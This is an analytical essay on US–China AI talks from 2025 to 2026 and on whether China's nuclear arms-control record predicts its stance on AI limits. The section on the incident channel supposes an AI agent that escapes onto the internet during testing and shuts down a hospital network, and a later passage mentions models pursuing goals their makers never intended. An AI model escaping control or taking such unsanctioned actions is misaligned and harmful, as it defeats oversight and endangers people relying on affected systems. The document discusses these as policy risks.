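Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. According to Sun, both sides said afterwards that they would continue to advance cooperation in AI. Sun concludes that Republican and Democratic governments alike see a need to keep talking to China about AI. The promise included no dates or subjects, and no official talks followed that winter.

Some Chinese experts wanted more dialogue and cooperation. AI Safety in China reports that at Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai, from a government research academy, called for official AI talks to resume. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

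MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. No Chinese organisation received access, and Dario Amodei refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

The sequence of events gives some support to McGuire's argument that China will negotiate when the American lead is wide. China saw in Mythos a dangerous skill that its own models lacked. But Zhao and Fu had called for cooperation before Mythos appeared, and the Chinese government has not said that the model changed the government's position.

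Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its purpose was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. The Chinese Foreign Ministry described a much broader purpose. Its spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) that the two countries should promote AI development and improve AI governance, and did not mention non-state actors.

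Both governments want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, but an effective rule would burden China more, because its developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see any pressure to restrict open models as a hidden attempt to hold back its AI industry. They advise Washington to discuss making these models safer instead. The Trump administration would also have trouble asking China to give up open models, since its own July 2025 AI plan encourages American companies to publish them.

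### The September talks

Bessent had said in May that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. Quartz (2026) cited a July Reuters report that he would lead the American side. Asia Times (2026) found Chinese state media and commentators suspicious of American motives. They claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, and they expected more restrictions to follow.

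US and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI in the days before Xi's visit to Washington, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), Bessent focused on setting up a direct line for AI incidents.

Putting trade negotiators in charge was a change from Geneva. Fudan University saw a practical reason for it, since the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable channel. The university also expected the change to steer the AI talks towards trade and export controls.

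Several American analysts wanted to keep export controls out of the AI talks. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude them entirely, and they quote McGuire saying the same. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, would leave them to economic negotiators, but in 2026 the economic negotiators were the people discussing AI safety.

The arrangement could make a deal easier, because the same officials can trade concessions on one issue for concessions on the other. It could also let chips take time away from safety again, as they did in Geneva. China still wanted looser chip controls when Xi arrived in Washington, and he is not known to have secured any by the time he left.

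### The two accounts of the Washington summit

After the September summit, each government published its own list of results. Berkowitz reports the White House's wording, as does Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*. Huizhong Wu of the Associated Press (2026) reports China's wording in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* and describes the one-page statement as light on details.

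| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| What to call the technology | "Super intelligence", a term it says both sides agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next by November | An AI dialogue in November |
| Emergencies | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |
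| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |
| Limits on AI | None | None |

The two texts differ only in the name, which matters little for a telephone line but could matter for a rule. If a later agreement covered only "super intelligence", one government might argue that an ordinary model fell outside it. Kimmel warns of a similar problem with the phrase "secure and controllable", which Xi used in July. It can mean protecting users from a dangerous system or protecting China from foreign technology.

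### What the incident channel could do

An incident channel would be most useful when one country could mistake an accident for an attack. Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua researcher cited by AI Safety in China, raised this danger before the Beijing summit. Suppose an AI agent, a program that can act on its own, escapes onto the internet while an American company is testing it and shuts down a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese investigators trace the shutdown to the United States. Beijing is less likely to retaliate if Washington has already warned it that the agent is loose.

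The channel would work only if the company noticed the escape and told its government, Washington then admitted the failure to a rival, and Beijing believed the admission. The last step may be the hardest, because a government that had deliberately attacked a network could use the channel to call the attack an accident.

The two governments have not said who would answer the line or how soon they would have to report an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what information a warning would contain.

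In early 2023, a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, and the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on an existing line between the two militaries. The Chinese military did not connect the call, according to Kimmel, who thinks an AI hotline could also go unanswered in a crisis.

Even so, China's agreement to set up the channel is a change from its reluctance to discuss such measures for nuclear weapons. AI may not be the reason, since at the same summit China also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. It was becoming more willing to set up emergency lines in general, probably because relations with Washington had improved.

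### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the new dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance this work.

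The day after that meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The agreement he described goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

China described the conversation in more general terms. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) points out that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned no specific restriction on military systems.

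Bessent may have reported a private understanding that China preferred not to publish, or he may have read a military meaning into the phrase about human control that Xi uses in most of his speeches on AI. He called the result a major achievement of Trump's trip, so he had a reason to make it sound definite. A Chinese official repeating the word "military" in public would remove most of the doubt.

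The rule would still need a definition. Bessent's two phrases differ in scope, since armies make many military decisions that are not major actions. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. For example, an officer might send 100 drones to destroy any tank they find in a valley. If approving the operation is enough, one order satisfies the rule and the drones choose every target themselves. If a human must confirm each strike, the attack could need 100 decisions, and jamming the drones' radio link would stop it.

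Neither government has said which of these it meant or how it would monitor the other, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A drone that waits for human approval can look identical to one that does not, and an army could switch a drone from one mode to the other with a software update.

The November session of the dialogue may not have taken place, since neither government appears to have announced one by early December, apart from the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen. China's account of the summit included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but there was no sign of the exchange on testing that Bessent had described nine days earlier.

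Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on the German investment site aktiencheck.de, cites a report that AI regulation would be on the agenda. It also reports that China planned its own export controls on some AI products, which would give Beijing something more to bargain with.

### Washington's opposition to limits

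The United States has opposed limits on AI more openly than China has. On the first day of the September summit, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He apparently meant the rules, not the technology, since he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cost the United States its lead. In Shenzhen he told Asian and Pacific leaders that his government opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He did say the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He and Xi agreed that guardrails were good but did not define any.

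The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) reports that Trump also claimed in September that leaving AI where it was "is China's position also". If so, Xi privately rejected new limits while publicly calling for human control. These positions are compatible, because China has never said that human control requires a cap. But Trump is the only source for what China told him, as he was for the supposed Chinese request to cut 2,000 nuclear weapons.

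The two governments also disagree about what a fair limit would be. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that fairness meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese supplement carried by the Los Angeles Times. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A freeze would suit Bessent because it would preserve that lead, while an equal ceiling would fit Wang's definition of fairness.

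### Four kinds of result

The results of these meetings fall into four kinds: rules of conduct, limits on capability, communication (passing on warnings), and exchange of practice (sharing methods, such as those for testing models).

| Result | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva session, May 2024 | Exchange of practice | Held once; drifted into trade |
| Seoul text on military AI, September 2024 | Rule of conduct | The United States endorsed it, China declined |
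| Human control of nuclear use, Lima, November 2024 | Rule of conduct | Both presidents affirmed it |
| Promise of AI cooperation, Busan, October 2025 | None; a general intention | No known follow-up until 2026 |
| Government dialogue, agreed in Beijing, May 2026 | Exchange of practice | Trade negotiators met in September; no known separate session in November |
| Incident channel, Washington, September 2026 | Communication | Agreed, but without published rules |
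| Human involvement in military decisions, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Rule of conduct | The United States announced it; China confirmed only human control in general |
| A cap on models or computing power | Limit on capability | No known proposal from either government |

Analysts disagreed over how much the talks should try to achieve. McGuire wanted agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI, and was willing to accept modest ones on American AI. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hoped for a way to manage crises and for agreed red lines on uses such as cyberattacks. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both were asking for too much too soon. They proposed that each government share its methods and adopt whatever precautions it thought wise, without making them conditional on the other side's behaviour.

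Acting in parallel like this works when a precaution is worth taking alone. A country that keeps humans in charge of its own nuclear weapons avoids a disastrous machine error whether or not its rival does the same. But if only one country stopped training better models, it would fall behind, so each would want proof that the other had stopped too. MacCarthy and Schonander's approach could therefore produce more rules like the one from Lima but is unlikely to produce a cap. They would consider red lines and restrictions on releasing models only after the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

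Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people who take part in unofficial talks on AI safety to rate the chances of progress on 12 AI topics. The former officials gave better than even odds to only two, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in widely shared software. The people from the unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The survey is small and drew largely on Kimmel's own contacts, but the officials' scepticism matches the results so far, since nuclear use is the only subject on which both governments have published the same specific rule.

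Kimmel also reports a harsher view, that both governments may want to be seen talking without changing anything. A dialogue makes each look responsible and can delay binding rules. The slow pace of the AI talks and the missing November session are consistent with this view. The incident channel is harder to explain this way, because a government that only wanted to look responsible would not need to promise warnings that its rival might later demand.

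### The case questions

| Question | Lima statement, 2024 | Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Military decisions, Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did China stand? | Behind in AI; about 600 warheads | Six months or more behind in models, far behind in chips | The same |
| What would the limit have fixed in place? | Nothing; both could keep building weapons and models | Nothing | Nothing; it would restrict use, not capability |
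| Who wrote it? | Both governments | Both governments | No joint text published |
| How would the parties have checked it? | No checks | No checks; each relies on the other's warnings | No known checks |
| What did the other side offer China? | The same promise | The same warnings, and no relief on chips | The same promise, by the American account |
| What did China do? | Affirmed the rule | Agreed to both, without published details | Affirmed human control of AI in general |

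China has accepted only measures that need no inspectors, as the secrecy explanation predicts. But the United States has not proposed inspections, so the talks do not show how China would respond to such a proposal.

The talks provide even less evidence about the role of China's inferiority, because Washington has not offered a cap at the present American level. Because of Trump's opposition, China has not had to say whether it would accept one.

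Distrust and linkage explain the timing better. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel during a year of friendly summits, after a long gap that included a trade war. The exception is the Lima statement, which Xi agreed to when relations were poor. It required no further meetings or exchange of information, whereas the dialogue and the channel depend on both governments continuing to cooperate.

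The exchange on testing methods could reveal more about China's incentives than another statement by the presidents. To compare tests, Chinese officials would have to describe how Chinese developers test for dangerous abilities, and perhaps what they found. That would give some information about Chinese models without limiting them. If China shared such results while still behind the United States, fear of exposing its weaknesses would be a less convincing reason for it to refuse limits on AI.

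## The dispute over whether the nuclear record predicts AI cooperation

Analysts often use China's nuclear record to predict how it would respond to a proposed cap on AI. Some expect China to refuse limits on AI for the same reasons it has stayed out of nuclear limits for six decades. Others think the comparison is misleading because AI and nuclear weapons differ so much.

People who think the nuclear record predicts China's behavior on AI mainly make a claim about its government's habits, which might carry over to any technology, while their critics mainly compare the technologies. Chinese leaders could treat two very different technologies the same way, so showing that AI is unlike a warhead does not prove that China will behave differently.

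### McGuire's argument

McGuire makes the fullest case that the record does predict China's conduct. Before he worked on AI policy for Biden, he was the State Department's lead expert on US–Russian arms control in Trump's first term. His argument has five steps:

1. Chinese leaders see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages.
2. They never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, so they lack the sense of shared danger that pushed the superpowers to agree.
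3. They would regard any limit on China's AI as a form of arms control.
4. They believe China can catch up, and will refuse anything that might stop it.
5. They would negotiate seriously only if the American lead became wide and kept growing, because they would then have more to fear from American AI.

McGuire concludes that the United States should apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in its export controls, widening its lead from eight months to 18 or 24, and seeking an agreement from that position. He rejects relaxing the controls because that would mean relying on China's goodwill, and he rejects keeping the present policy because that would mean waiting for an AI disaster to change China's mind.

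Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, supports the first step from experience. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He writes in Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* that even the one-sentence Lima statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere, so agreeing to it also meant that China had to differ publicly with a partner.

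Chinese officials were just as suspicious in the nuclear talks of 2020. Zhao said in The Diplomat's *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control* (2020) that Beijing was strongly convinced that Washington was using China as an excuse to end its treaties with Russia. If he is right, Fu Cong's public accusation that year reflected a sincere belief.

The Diplomat's *Will Trump's Arms Control Dreams for China Come True?* (2020) adds that an agreement locking in American superiority would face strong opposition in China because it would revive the memory of what the Chinese call the "unequal treaties", which Western powers forced on the country in the nineteenth century. The article also argues that such an agreement makes little sense for a country whose military position has improved since the 1990s, which is close to McGuire's point about catching up. The memory of the unequal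 treaties should matter most when foreigners have written the terms. It did not stop China from signing the 1996 test ban, which preserved an American lead but was negotiated with China's help.

### How well the steps hold

Other countries besides China have seen arms control as a contest. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* uses the 1972 treaty on missile defences as its main example of such mixed motives. The superpowers agreed on limits while each was trying to gain from them, so seeing arms control as a contest should by itself lead to hard bargaining rather than refusal.

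McGuire makes a better argument when he reports that leading Chinese military strategists think Soviet concessions in arms talks weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. A government that believes this has reason to avoid such talks, and to bargain hard if it does join them.

His claim about the Cuban Missile Crisis is only partly right. He writes that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations produced no substantive results before the crisis, but that the two countries signed the hotline agreement and the partial test ban in 1963. The claim about the years before the crisis is nearly true of formal agreements on their own nuclear forces. But in December 1959 both had signed the Antarctic Treaty with ten other countries. The treaty bans military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and lets each party inspect the others' stations. The two countries also stopped nuclear tests,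 without a treaty requiring it, from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed them in September 1961. By 1963 they had been discussing a test ban for five years, so the crisis probably hastened an agreement already in preparation.

The crisis also left the two sides' hardest disagreement, over inspections, unresolved. Daley recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. They never agreed on a number and left underground tests out of the treaty, which shows that a frightening event can make leaders want an agreement without making them accept inspectors.

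In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese–Soviet border, Soviet officials hinted at a nuclear strike and many Chinese leaders left Beijing for safety. McGuire is therefore wrong that Chinese leaders have no comparable experience. But the episode does little to support his opponents, because China did not respond by seeking limits on its arsenal. This suggests that an AI crisis might not push China towards limits either.

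Anthropic's announcement of Mythos was the nearest thing to an AI crisis before the 2026 talks. The Los Angeles Times reported that it alarmed both governments and prompted discussion of an emergency channel. But the US position changed more than China's. Sullivan says the Trump administration had shown little interest in an AI dialogue until a few weeks before the May summit, whereas McGuire says China had wanted one for years.

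McGuire asserts, without much evidence, that China would treat a limit on AI as arms control. The 2024 Geneva meeting gives his claim some support. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. The delegates evidently suspected that safety talks might be used to hold China back. But they were responding to a general discussion, not to a draft limit that applied equally to both countries.

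The evidence on whether China's leaders expect to catch up is mixed. Zheng Yongnian, a Chinese political scientist, said in a 2024 interview that China had a significant chance of surpassing the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *Zheng Yongnian*. In October 2026, Sullivan put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). But Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Some leaders of China's top AI companies had said they might never catch up. China's political leaders may be more optimistic than its engineers, or may know less about how far behind China is.

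Scott Kennedy, who studies the Chinese economy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, told the same newspaper that the Chinese see several races in AI and care most about spreading it through manufacturing and other industries. If he is right, China would give up less by accepting a cap on the most capable models than McGuire assumes. Remler doubts Kennedy's view and thinks China has fallen behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal.

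Chinese negotiators could also exaggerate how far behind they are. The newspaper describes a pattern in which Beijing pleads weakness and wins better terms, citing China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Being behind could then be both a real worry for China and a useful bargaining position, as it has been in nuclear talks.

### Whether "maximum pressure" would work

China's rejection of the 1963 test ban seems to count against McGuire's policy, because China had no bomb at the time and was as far behind the nuclear powers as it could be.

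McGuire's best defence would be that China's willingness to accept a limit depends on whether it hopes to catch up, not on how far behind it is. The dates fit this argument, since in 1963 China was only 14 months from a successful test, which would end the worst of its weakness. A government that expects relief so soon has good reason to refuse a limit, however large the gap.

The reply also makes his policy harder to carry out. Besides building a wide lead, the United States would have to convince China that the gap could not be closed. Neither the loss of Soviet help nor American hostility convinced China of that in the early 1960s. In AI, each gain in efficiency gives Chinese leaders another reason to hope they can catch up. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* says export controls have encouraged Chinese researchers to get more out of each chip, and cites DeepSeek's R1 model.

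The decades after 1964 are a different test because China remained far behind the superpowers. If a lasting gap makes a weaker state negotiate, China should have sought a deal that restrained both sides, but even its 1982 offer required the superpowers to cut first. China could wait because a modest number of surviving warheads would deter an attack, however many its rivals had.

Unlike with nuclear weapons, there may be no point at which a country has enough AI capability, because an older model may be little use against the newest cyberattacks. If so, a wide American lead in AI would worry China more than a wide lead in warheads did, and pressure might succeed where it failed before. McGuire's policy would then work because AI is unlike nuclear weapons, which is a problem for an argument that starts from the nuclear record.

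Widening the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24 would also take time. If export controls stopped all Chinese progress, the lead would grow by one month every month, reaching 18 months after ten months and 24 after 16. If they only cut China's pace to half of America's, it would take 20 and 32 months. If AI capability doubles every four months, the American advantage would rise from a factor of 4 to about 23 with an 18-month lead and 64 with a 24-month lead. In the meantime, neither country's models would be under any agreed limit, and the American ones would be getting much more capable.

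The United States might also lose interest in a deal as its lead grew. Daley points out that a country with a large, lasting advantage has no incentive to join a monitoring scheme that weakens it, even if the country behind would welcome one. Maximum pressure could therefore make the United States less willing to offer limits even as it made China more willing to accept them. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-takes-all race. A 64-fold lead would be unlikely to convince them that they needed an agreement.

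McGuire expects China to concede more than the United States in such a deal, with only modest limits on American models. He also thinks China would comply, because the United States, with its superior AI, would catch it cheating. That is plausible for cheating that leaves traces on networks, but it is harder to see how a better model would help find a hidden data centre if American intelligence had collected no evidence of one.

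### The case that the comparison misleads

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Escaping the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy", 2025) that people who compare AI with nuclear technology make two mistakes.

Su and Jia call the first the "disruptive technology" error. People make it when they group AI with nuclear technology because each stood out from the other technologies of its time. Technologies can stand out for different reasons, and Su and Jia find that these two differ in how they spread, what dangers they create and how governments can control them.

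States developed nuclear technology in secret laboratories and needed scarce materials such as uranium, whereas AI has advanced largely through openly shared research and becomes valuable only when people apply it widely. Su and Jia describe the nuclear regulator's problem as unequal information, because the regulator knows what the danger is but may not know where the material is. They describe the problem with AI as "shared ignorance". Neither the regulator nor the developer can list all the dangers in advance, so inspectors cannot search for every danger as they can for hidden plutonium.

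Su and Jia call the second mistake the "Cold War" error. The American and Soviet blocs hardly traded with each other, whereas the United States and China share supply chains, and many other governments and companies help shape AI. Treating the two countries as Cold War enemies could encourage the arms race that people want to avoid. Su and Jia add that rules modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would remind latecomers how that treaty restricted them. Countries might then hurry to develop AI before anyone agreed on the rules.

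Zheng reached a similar conclusion by comparing how people use the two technologies. He said that nuclear weapons serve mostly as a deterrent and are remote from daily life, while people use AI every day and it spreads too easily for anyone to restrict completely. He hoped the US–China talks would not become another "nuclear weapons negotiation", since the American and Soviet talks had produced only a cautious "cold peace". He accepted, however, that the threat of mutual destruction had led the superpowers to negotiate.

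Sullivan sees some merit in the nuclear comparison but agrees that AI needs other methods. Private companies lead its development in the United States, terrorists could misuse it, and a model might pursue goals its makers never intended. He writes that nuclear negotiators broadly knew what a bomb could do, while experts disagree about whether AI will change the world within a few years or over several decades. This uncertainty makes it harder for either government to know what it would give up under a cap.

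The argument that AI spreads too easily to control is strongest for models that already exist. Training a new frontier model still takes thousands of advanced chips, and Su and Jia themselves note that computing power became a bottleneck with the rise of large language models. The two governments could limit a few of the largest training runs without restricting the translation tools and factory systems that people already use.

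Su and Jia also predict that technology blockades will backfire, citing DeepSeek, but chip controls can both slow China down and encourage substitutes.

Su and Jia warn that people sometimes choose a historical comparison because it supports a policy they already want, and they accuse American hawks of doing this with the Cold War. Their warning also applies to the alternatives they suggest, including electricity and the steam engine. No country accepted a limit on its electricity use, so that comparison suits a government that wants to keep building AI.

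Most of the differences Su and Jia describe explain why an AI agreement would need a different design, but do not show that China would be more willing to sign it. The economic ties between the two countries come closer to showing this, because they give each government something to offer, though also something to withhold.

A better reason to expect different conduct is that AI might threaten the Communist Party's power. In September 2026 China's spy chief published an article warning of this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). A US official told the newspaper that the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. Chinese leaders never had to worry that a stored warhead would start acting on its own. Their fear of AI gives them a motive for restraint that does not depend on how far they trail the United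 States. However, they could act on that fear through domestic rules alone, unless they also feared that an American model might escape control.

### Rejecting both the comparison and an agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) agree with Su and Jia that AI is not a weapon that governments can count and cap, and they call treating it as one a "category error". The same model can draft a legal document and then a fraudulent email, with nothing for an inspector to see. Su and Jia want broad international cooperation, but Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should sign nothing, move as fast as it can and deny China advanced technology. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the part of their article that makes the "category error" point.

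Dodge and Hochberg also disagree with McGuire about what China wants. McGuire expects China to refuse serious limits so that it can catch up, but Dodge and Hochberg think it favours AI arms control because limits would slow the United States while China ignored them. Both views could be right if China would welcome a limit that nobody could check but refuse one with inspectors. However, Dodge and Hochberg base their claim partly on China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025, which contains no cap, and China has not asked for the kind of arms control they fear.

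Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors could not monitor computing power, yet they want the United States to keep it from China, which also requires knowing where the chips are. If officials can trace chips well enough to deny them to China, they can probably count at least some of them for an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg admit that enforcement is leaky, citing smuggling and remote access. Leaks on that scale would weaken the policy they recommend as well as the one they reject.

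They dismiss the nuclear comparison but still rely on the history of arms control. Their best example is the Treaty of Versailles, which limited Germany's forces after the First World War. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking it but did too little to stop it, so better monitoring would not have solved the problem.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, favours talks but not binding limits, and cites two historical warnings. In 1922 five powers limited their battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely, after the other four had planned their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

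The naval treaty is a weaker warning than it seems. Coe and Vaynman call its limits on large warships the most successful arms control of the period, because spies could verify them without inspectors. Japan also left openly, so the other powers could see that they needed to respond. The Soviet biological programme is a closer parallel to the danger in AI, because legal and illegal work look so similar. Daley notes that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A US–China limit on AI would therefore depend heavily on whether inspectors could tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

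### When inspection endangers the inspected state

An example with invented numbers shows when inspection rescues a deal in Coe and Vaynman's model and when it ruins one. If we leave out discounting of the future, a deal deters cheating when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λ(W − V) − k

Suppose a secret effort to arm has a 20 percent chance of success (λ = 0.2), success would bring a gain of 40 (W − V), and the effort costs 2 (k). The temptation to cheat is then 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 6. If the deal creates a total gain of 10 (S), it holds only when the other side has at least a 50 percent chance (τ) of detecting a failed effort. The deal would not hold with satellites that offer a 30 percent chance, but it would if inspectors raised the chance to 80 percent.

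Now suppose that what the inspectors learn makes an attack worth x more to the watching state, and that nothing else changes. That state will keep the deal only if the deal also gives it x more, so the most it can offer the inspected state falls to 10 − x. The condition becomes

(0.2 + 0.8τ)(10 − x) ≥ 6

With an 80 percent chance of detection, the deal survives if x is at most about 2.9. If x is above 4, the deal fails even if inspectors catch every violation.

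States with no banned weapons to hide have still resisted inspection because they feared that rivals would exploit what inspectors learned. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed the weakness of its forces.

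A small nuclear arsenal has the same problem. If inspectors learn the location of 80 missiles on each side, a country with 1,000 missiles still has 920 that its rival cannot find, but a country with 100 has only 20. The inspection does little harm to the first country but could leave the second without a deterrent. As China's arsenal grows and becomes more mobile, x should fall and inspection should become less dangerous for China.

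The largest data centres are hard to hide, so confirming their locations would reveal little. Inspectors could still learn how often a site breaks down and how quickly a company runs its experiments. A rival could use this information to plan sanctions, sabotage or its own research, but rarely to disarm the other side in one strike. For an ordinary commercial site, x is therefore probably smaller than for a missile base. It could be much larger if the site is also used for military or intelligence work.

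In AI, the United States may have more reason to fear inspectors than it did in most nuclear talks. Its leading companies know methods that Chinese companies could copy with fewer chips. Inspections would expose China's chip supply and might expose the knowledge that keeps the United States ahead. If both refused inspectors, China's refusal would not show that it was repeating its nuclear habits.

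*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better technology may not remove the conflict, because states can use the information that confirms compliance to gain a military advantage. Suppose a data centre sends a weekly report containing only the words "below the limit". Daley warns that a rival could combine a series of these reports with power use, satellite images and hiring records to work out when a new model was due. The inspected country might then restrict its reports, which would leave more doubt about its compliance and lead the other side to demand more access.

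Daley's remedy is to separate the answer inspectors need from everything else they might learn. The inspected country could also check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this extra information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the method works across a whole agreement or against a determined government. Daley suggests that experts begin joint tests before the governments agree on limits. Scientists did this for the comprehensive test ban, although it took them two decades.

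Daley uses nuclear history as a guide to verification but doubts that it shows whether rivals will want restraint. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability. Rivals in an AI race may have no similar reason to stop if the winner might gain a lasting monopoly.

### What would change each side's mind

The people in this dispute rarely say what evidence would prove them wrong, but their arguments imply some tests.

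| Claim | What should weaken it |
|---|---|
| China will refuse AI limits, as it has refused nuclear ones | China accepts an equal ceiling with real checks while it is still catching up |
| A much wider American lead would make China negotiate | The lead reaches 18 months or more, and China responds only with countermeasures and more domestic chips |
| The nuclear comparison misleads | China meets a fair and specific AI proposal with its nuclear conditions: the leader must cut first, by an amount China will not name, and without inspectors in China |
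| No AI agreement with China could be safe | Joint trials reliably find hidden training runs without exposing much else, and China then keeps a limited agreement for several years |

Whether a wider American lead would make China more willing to accept limits can be tested without a new American proposal, since the lead may change anyway, but the result could be hard to interpret. If China offered limits after its models fell further behind, McGuire would credit the pressure, but an AI accident or better relations with Washington might have caused the same change. His explanation would be more convincing if China made the offer while relations were poor and no accident had occurred. The offer would also have to include limits on China's own models, since China has often asked the stronger side to restrain itself first.
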